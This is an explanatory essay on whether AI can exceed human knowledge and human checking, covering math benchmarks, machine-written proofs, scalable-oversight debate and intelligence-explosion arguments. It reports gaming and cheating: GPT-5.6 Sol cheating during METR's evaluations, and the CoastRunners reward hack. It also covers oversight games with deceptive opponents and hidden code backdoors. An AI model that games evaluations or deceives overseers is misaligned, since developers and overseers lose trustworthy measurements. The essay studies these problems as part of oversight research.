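FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

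Even a perfect score on FrontierMath would be consistent with the data claim. Somebody knew every answer before the model tried, so the score couldn't show that the model had surpassed the mathematicians who wrote the problems. A test with known answers also can't distinguish a model that is slightly better than the people who wrote the test from one that is vastly better, since both would get everything right.

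An open problem is a better test of the data claim, because nobody has written down an answer for a model to learn. If a model finds a correct solution, it has added to what people know. But a problem may be considered open only because nobody remembers the solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős's problems pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Some open problems are also fairly easy but have attracted little attention, so solving one doesn't show that a model is better than the best mathematicians.

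AI systems had solved 2 of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch's set within its fixed budget. The data claim implies that they should have solved none, and good mathematicians have failed for decades to solve many of these problems. A defender of the claim could reasonably point out that 2 of 68 is about 3%, while AI systems solve nearly 100% of problems with known answers. But a low score on open problems is weak evidence of a limit at the human level, because people hadn't solved them either.

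On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have had little time to judge which results are important. But if even a few of the substantial ones are correct and new, the data claim is false for mathematics.

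### Where there is no quick check

Mathematics and programming are unusually favourable subjects. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" where the right answer is unclear. No program can check whether a history of the First World War has the causes right, or whether a school reform will help pupils in twenty years. For such questions, developers usually have to rely on human graders.

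David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that AI systems should learn from the consequences of their actions instead of from human examples. They think human data are running out as a source of progress, and that a system judged by human experts can't discover good ideas that the experts fail to appreciate. A health assistant could learn from measurements of its user's sleep and heart rate, and a system that designs materials could learn from tests of their strength. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early example. It started with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

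Their argument is a convincing reply to the claim that human writing is all there is to learn from. People learned most of what they know about the world by observing it and trying things, and a machine can do the same. But somebody still has to decide what to measure. A health assistant that optimised heart rate alone might give terrible advice about everything else.

Persuasion falls between these extremes. A debate about taxes has no correct answer, but researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, or by counting how much money they give. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising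 real donations.

This is good evidence that machines can surpass skilled people outside mathematics, programming and games. It's weaker evidence that they have found methods of persuasion unknown to people. An earlier study, led by Hackenburg in 2025, found that AI systems persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. A machine that can instantly recall a relevant fact about almost anything has an advantage over any human debater, even if every fact came from human writing. The study also found that the techniques that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Rewarding a system for changing minds can therefore make it extraordinarily persuasive without making it any better at finding out what is true.

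It can be hard to tell what a machine contributed to a scientific discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model had unpublished human work to draw on. It may still have noticed something the group had missed, but the case isn't evidence that a model made a discovery people had not already made or nearly made. A clearer test would require a record of everything the model had received and a prediction made before anyone did the experiment.

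Laboratory science gives a machine far fewer chances to learn than a game does. A thousand laboratories, each completing one experiment a day, would take more than 13 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A pretrained model would need far fewer experiments, because it has already learned a lot of biology and could rule out most bad ideas in advance. Simulations could also replace some experiments where scientists know the underlying laws well enough to build accurate ones. But nobody has measured how many real experiments would still be needed.

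## Who can check the work of a machine that knows more than people do?

The checking claim is strongest in subjects with no proof checker and no quick experiment, where developers mostly rely on human judges. Training makes a model do more of whatever its judges reward. Suppose the judges compare pairs of answers to questions they don't understand. If they choose at random, their choices cancel out and the model learns nothing about which answers are right. But if they choose the more confident answer 60% of the time, the model learns to sound confident, which can raise human approval without making its answers more correct.

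The judges don't have to be very good, though. If they pick the better answer 55% of the time and their mistakes are random, enough comparisons will still train the model toward better answers, for the same reason that a network could learn to recognize digits from labels that were mostly wrong. Shared mistakes again do the most harm, and people probably share many of their mistakes about work they can't follow, because they rely on the same few signs of quality, such as length and fluency.

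### Checking against solving

The main reply to the checking claim is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes 169 divisions, but checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. The difference grows very quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, in a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

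AI systems have already helped find new answers that are this easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two co-authors used Claude to find such grids for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. The smallest has 668 rows. People can check it without knowing how it was found, by having a computer compare 222,778 pairs of rows, or about 149 million pairs of entries, which takes about a second.

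If they had claimed instead that no grid with 668 rows exists, mathematicians would have had nothing to count and would have had to follow an argument. Long arguments are much harder to check, because one bad step among thousands can invalidate everything after it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warns that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI at first thought one of those attempts was likely to be correct, then reconsidered after experts criticised it.

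Forecasts have definite answers but are slow to check. Suppose the best human forecasters get 55% of some difficult yes-or-no questions right, and a machine gets 60%. Developers would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If the questions were about the next ten years, developers would also have to wait ten years to train on the results.

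Research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches deserve years of work, is even harder to judge, because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced. On questions of value, such as how much a government should spend to prevent a small chance of disaster, people can agree on every fact and still disagree on the answer, so cleverer judges might not settle these questions.

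### Faults in the tests

Even when a program can do the checking, people usually have to write the test, and some of their tests have been badly flawed. Specialists wrote the problems in FrontierMath, but the corrected version Epoch AI published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them.

Errors like these matter most for the best models. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and a model that scores 95% must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original programmer's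 solution can pass a test that a correct new solution fails. OpenAI suggested the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later audit in 2026 found faults in that too.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust.

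This evidence partly supports the checking claim. People did find the faults, so human checking hadn't failed completely. But FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified had both been in use for more than a year by then, and a developer who trained a model on faulty tests like these would have rewarded wrong answers until people found the faults.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased AI model, far more than people could read and check. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

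OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that this kind of software is older and much more literal than a language model. The kernel does not accept a proof just because it sounds convincing. OpenAI had formalised all ten of the results it released in August (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*), so the October release was a step back in this respect.

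The first errors became public within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, some to repair a proof and others to clarify its conditions (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). It's unclear who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

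Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but hardly anyone had read the manuscripts, so the number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many are wrong. Liu reports that OSVerify, a system that uses one AI agent to propose errors in a proof and another to decide whether each error is real, checked 11 of them and found mistakes in every one. OpenAI's own model had overlooked all of these mistakes. Liu helped to build such tools, and 11 manuscripts are a small sample, but the result suggests that mistakes could be common. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more concerned about the ones with no Lean proof, some of which he thinks may contain serious errors.

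An error in one manuscript can also affect others, as the withdrawals showed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, found manuscripts that depend on other unverified ones. It also lists headline proofs that it did not independently check. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether a computer can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.

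Some of the papers are so badly written that experts struggle to read far enough to look for errors. Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?*, an article by a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Outsiders also can't check a proof that hasn't been released. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, but withheld the 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

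Asking other AI models to read the papers helps less than one might hope. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a proof with gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed. The gaps came to light on the second day of GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-day effort to translate the paper into Lean. So an AI model may find errors that the same kind of system missed on reading, if it has to write the proof in a form that Lean's kernel can check.

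### A proof nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and that a version in ordinary prose is more than 250,000 pages long. Reading that version at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

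A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the correct one.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not a similar one.
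4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Claude wrote one of these checkers, called con-leche. Lean's own checker had also accepted every module, which matters because it would be alarming if the system that produced the proof had also written its only checker. Con-leche also comes with a formal argument that it can't accept a false proof. According to Maier, a few further runs were unfinished on 22 November, though no check had rejected the proof.

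If the verdict stands, it refutes the strongest form of the checking claim, that people can't confirm an answer nobody understands. The people involved had to trust only a short statement and a small checking program, both of which people can understand, and didn't have to follow the argument itself.

The proof would also confirm a result claimed in one of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The result follows immediately from the Riemann Hypothesis, but the manuscript's own argument for it could still be wrong.

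A valid Lean proof of a theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Their proof factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put their proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

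Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper gives a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen told the press he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

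People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and they often get this wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven more, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers could confirm each finding once the models had pointed it out. Machines can therefore help with the checking that people still have to do.

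None of this explains why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet (ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). That lack of understanding is a loss for mathematics, but it doesn't suggest that the machine has stopped at the human level. The bigger limitation is that few subjects outside mathematics can be put into Lean. Nobody knows how to state formally that a drug is safe or that a policy is wise.

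### Giving a weak judge some help

One proposal for such subjects is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge only has to understand the exchange and not the whole subject.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. The debaters had read a long story, and the judge, who had not, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive debaters might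 have misled them.

But these judges lacked information rather than ability, since any of the human judges could have read the story and answered the question. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also includes questions in subjects such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything the debaters could but was less capable. That is closer to the situation of a person judging a superintelligence. On these questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

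Debate also has a known weakness with long arguments, because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible parts that the honest one knows there must be an error but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proved that a modified form of debate can avoid this, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how probable each part is. Nobody knows how many real arguments are stable in this sense.

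In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a deceptive opponent, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how well oversight would work in stages, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the game Mafia, 10.0% at finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4% in a war game. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%.

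These figures come from a few simple games, so they are a poor guide to how well any particular company's oversight would work, but the differences between the games are more informative. Oversight worked about five times as often in debate as in the war game, so the task a developer gives the overseer may matter as much as how clever the overseer is. Formal checking can also help. *KAPPA* (2026) had AI agents check the proofs in statistics papers and back up their findings in Lean. The agents missed no published errors and raised no false alarms, but there were only three cases. Weak-to-strong training may also help where the stronger model has already learned what its judges are trying to teach.

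### Ability and aim

Even if none of these methods works well enough, the resulting system could still be capable, because a faulty reward can train it to be very good at the wrong thing.

In a well-known example that OpenAI described in 2016, its researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for the game's score. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way and not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never completed the course, but scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Samuel's checkers program would have gone wrong in much the same way if the sign of its scoring had been reversed.

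Even a reward that is correct throughout training can leave a system with the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

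The CoastRunners program never learned to win a race, so the bad reward did limit its ability at the task people cared about. This supports the "garbage in, garbage out" argument for any skill that a model can learn only from human ratings. If raters can't recognise good economic advice, a model that learns only from them may get better at impressing them without getting better at economics.

But today's models learn from several sources. A model can learn mathematics from a proof checker and programming from working tests, then learn how to treat people from ratings full of mistakes the raters share. The proof checker and tests would make it more capable whatever aims it learned from the ratings. It could therefore become far better than its makers at both subjects and still use those abilities for something they never intended.

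## Could machines carry on improving themselves where people cannot?

A machine far better than its makers at mathematics and programming would probably also be good at AI research, which relies heavily on both. If it became better than people at this research, they would no longer have to design its successors. Human limits would then matter only until somebody built the first such machine.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how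 to keep it under control.

He accepted part of the understanding claim, writing in his paper's abstract that people need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they can design an ultraintelligent machine. But he expected such machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this view, human ignorance can delay the first machine but doesn't limit later ones.

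### What the argument assumes

Chalmers (2010) set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive and lead to AI+, which will lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents this. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

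Getting from AI to AI+ requires a method that people can extend. Having children produces human intelligence, but people cannot extend that method to produce a genius. Machine learning is more promising because developers can usually improve a learning program or train it for longer.

The argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ depends on Good's reasoning. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, it can design a better machine than the best one they can design. If it is itself the best they can design, it can design something better than itself. But it doesn't follow that the new machine would be much better, and the gains might shrink with each generation. Chalmers therefore added the assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

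Let *G*(*x*) be the ability of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the greatest ability that *x* can give to a system it creates. Suppose people can create a machine with δ times their own ability, where δ is greater than 1. According to the thesis, multiplying *G* by δ also multiplies *G*′ by at least δ. The first machine can therefore create one with at least δ² times human ability, which can create one with at least δ³ times, and so on. After *n* generations,

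*G*(machine *n*) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(people).

If each machine is 10% more capable than its creator, the 49th has over 100 times human ability, which Chalmers used as an example of superintelligence. But he also considered the possibility that the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines would then never be more than about 21% more capable than people. The first machine is 10% more capable than people in both cases, so building it wouldn't show which case people were in.

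Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle within the self-improvement process itself. He was fairly optimistic about overcoming it, because small differences in ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. Turing, for instance, helped invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. This is good evidence that talent matters, but it covers only one generation of designers. The argument needs the returns to hold up over many generations, though, as Chalmers pointed out, only as many as it takes to reach superintelligence.

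If the designer claim were true, this process could not start, but Samuel's checkers program is a counterexample in checkers. Under Alexander's theorem, each generation would rank below the last, but only if every machine knew its successor was truthful. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue.

### Does a whole civilisation do the designing?

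François Chollet accepted in 2017 that people may eventually create AI more intelligent than any individual, but denied that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. In the passages that MIRI quotes in its reply, he argued that civilisation as a whole will create such a system, over a long time and with the help of books, computers and the internet, and that no single brain could. In his view, a machine slightly more intelligent than one person would therefore be no more able than a person to design its own successor, and would just contribute to civilisation as people do.

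Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no individual designs an AI system alone. A machine could be better than any one researcher and still not be better than the thousands of people who built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, said that a single system can sometimes get further than a whole civilisation has. People had studied Go for centuries and recorded what they learned, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks people combine their abilities inefficiently because speech carries so little information between brains.

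These examples refute the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation, but they don't show that a single system could do so in AI design. Go has exact rules that settle who has won, and Kasparov had learned from the same chess books as his opponents.

If designing an AI system takes an organisation, a company could set up an organisation of machines, using the millions of copies that Chan and colleagues thought possible. The company could give whatever one copy learned to the others, without teaching each one separately. A million copies would be worth less than a million different people, but Good's argument doesn't depend on a machine working alone.

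Chollet also argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts limit the benefit. He claimed that science has made roughly linear progress, even though better science produces better tools for doing science. Yudkowsky replied that people often get around such obstacles, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. So he also expected bottlenecks to cancel most of the extra speed, but he disagreed with Chollet about how much would remain.

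### Can anyone think themselves smarter?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang examined the concern that programs will keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Chiang pointed out that nobody knows how to make themselves more intelligent just by thinking. If even very clever people don't know how to do this, it isn't obvious why a very clever machine would.

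He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces unusually fast programs. It can compile itself, and the new version will run faster than the old one. But if the new version compiles itself again, it gets no faster, because it still uses the same method of translation.

A machine that did AI research could improve itself through experiments, though, and not just by thinking. Human researchers change a training program, use it to train a new model and test the result. A machine could do the same, and unlike a person trying to improve their own brain, it could alter a copy of itself and compare the copy with the original. These tests would give it feedback on its changes, which the compiler doesn't get. Chiang's argument therefore works against a system that learns only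 from itself but not against one that does experiments. The argument does suggest that progress would depend on how many experiments the machine could run.

### When does a feedback loop speed up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why an explosion might not follow even if machines did all of the research. Its model is about algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train an AI system to a given level. For example, matching the pretraining performance of GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year.

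Two feedback loops affect how fast this efficiency grows. Earlier discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find. More efficient training also produces more capable AI systems, which can help researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. When one link leads to another, their elasticities multiply. Progress then speeds up by itself, without more people or computers, if

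*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is its effect on AI capabilities, and *c* is the effect of capabilities on the rate of new improvements.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so when efficiency rises by 1%, improvements arrive 0.8% faster. Efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. If AI systems became more useful to researchers and *c* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and the percentage would grow each year. Chalmers's assumption can therefore be measured, at least in principle.

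In industries from farming to semiconductors, past discoveries alone have an elasticity well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. This history partly supports Thorstad (2022), who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for a singularity relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers does not overcome this problem. But unlike better seeds, better AI systems can do research in their own field, so the second loop could be much stronger in AI than elsewhere.

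The self-improvement loop can also weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human judgement, data and computing power as possible reasons. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, even infinitely fast programmers could only double its speed.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines in detail the objection that a shortage of computing power would prevent such an explosion, and finds it unconvincing. Forethought's later essay on data, however, accepts a version of the objection, because some improvements in training work better on larger models with more data. If researchers would have found improvements only half as fast with a fixed amount of computing power, this "could very plausibly block" an explosion based on software alone. So even if Forethought is right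 that data shortages won't prevent an explosion, something else might.

### Where there is no human work to copy

Forethought first considers the objection that training data can't keep growing exponentially. It replies that better software lets developers get the same abilities from less data and computing power, so a software-driven explosion would not need ever more data. The quality and coverage of the data are more serious problems.

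To get training data better than people can produce, an AI system has to construct it itself. It could spend a long time working out a good answer and then train a new model to give that answer quickly. The new model could spend just as long working out a still better answer, and so on. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. Experts can also set problems that they can't solve but whose solutions they can check.

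This takes a lot of computing power, and Forethought expects it to slow progress. It doesn't expect the handicap to grow with each step, because humans can't supply better examples for any step above the ceiling.

Forethought also describes how progress could speed up past the ceiling. Data may get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. If so, the present rate of progress already reflects this difficulty, which might disappear above the ceiling. Forethought thinks this less likely, because copying good work and creating better work seem quite different. It adds that data in many fields are already close to the ceiling. If progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small.

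The coverage problem arises with new techniques. Today's models have learned a great deal about the Transformer, the network design that most language models use, from the millions of explanations and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be no such collection to learn from. A system that matched human researchers on familiar techniques might do worse than them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

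According to Forethought, language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so they probably wouldn't understand a new technique properly from a handful of papers. To teach its invention to the next model, an AI system would have to generate many varied examples of the technique in use, or find a way for models to learn from fewer examples. A company could avoid this work by rejecting unfamiliar techniques, but then it might miss the best ones.

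Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to learn from far fewer examples fairly quickly, because people show that it is possible. Once AI could do this, new techniques would no longer be at such a disadvantage. An AI system might learn them faster than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn from few examples, so the human case is better evidence that such a method exists than that somebody will soon find it.

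### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. Suppose that without any handicap, the first step of an explosion would take 12 months and each later step 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total could never exceed 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many steps there were. If the handicap made every step take 50% longer, the limit would be 60 months.

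The handicap might grow instead. All three handicapped cases in the table begin with a step that takes 18 months rather than 12. In the last two columns, the factor by which the handicap lengthens each step increases by a fifth or by a half from one step to the next.

| Step | No handicap | Same handicap | Grows by a fifth | Grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
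| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 21.9 |
| Limit for all steps | 40 | 60 | 112.5 | None |

If the handicap grows by half each time, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. Ten steps would take almost 19 years. If the handicap grows by only a fifth, each step takes 0.84 times as long as the last, so progress still speeds up, though the whole process takes much longer. With these figures, the handicap must grow by more than about 43% per step to stop the acceleration. If each step would otherwise take 0.9 times as long as the last, growth of just over 11% would be enough.

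Nobody has measured how the handicap changes, but there is some indirect evidence. Some AI research can be judged by a quick numerical test, such as how fast a program runs or how accurately a model predicts text. These tests work just as well for a technique that no human has written about. AlphaGo Zero kept improving after it had passed the best human players, because the rules of Go still determined who had won. In this kind of research, the handicap probably grows slowly, if at all.

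But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, and they need new tests when their models become too capable for the old ones. Specialists made many mistakes when they wrote FrontierMath, and a reliable test for a machine better at mathematics than they were would presumably be even harder to write. New techniques may build on each other. A model might have to understand the first two techniques that AI systems invented before it could understand the third, and people would not have written about any of them. It seems quite plausible that the handicap would grow for these parts of the work.

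The evidence seems to favour a delay over a halt where tests are quick and reliable, but it is inconclusive elsewhere. A handicap would have to grow rapidly to turn a strong acceleration into a slowdown, but it could easily stop a weak one. The strength of the acceleration without a handicap therefore matters at least as much as the shortage of data.

### AI systems doing AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

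The two findings are consistent. Suppose the 26% were a share of the time a project takes, and Claude could do that part instantly. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 74, so research would be about 35% faster. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. Real projects are more complicated, because people can do other work while Claude is busy, and may try ideas that used to take too much effort.

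Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, so a model that overestimated its contribution could have raised the figure. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the important ideas. Claude might lead hundreds of routine tasks without making a discovery that changes how Anthropic trains its models.

Forethought's rough estimates give some idea of what a doubling would mean. It describes a stage at which a company would make as much progress using only AI systems as using only human researchers. People and machines would have different strengths, so together they might do the work of ten times as many researchers. If thinking and computing power contribute equally to better software, software would then improve about √10 times as fast, or roughly three times. AI progress also depends on larger computers, so overall progress would only be about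 twice as fast. If these figures are right, Anthropic's finding suggests that its models have not yet reached that stage.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents could complete a whole research project when there was no simple score to improve. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

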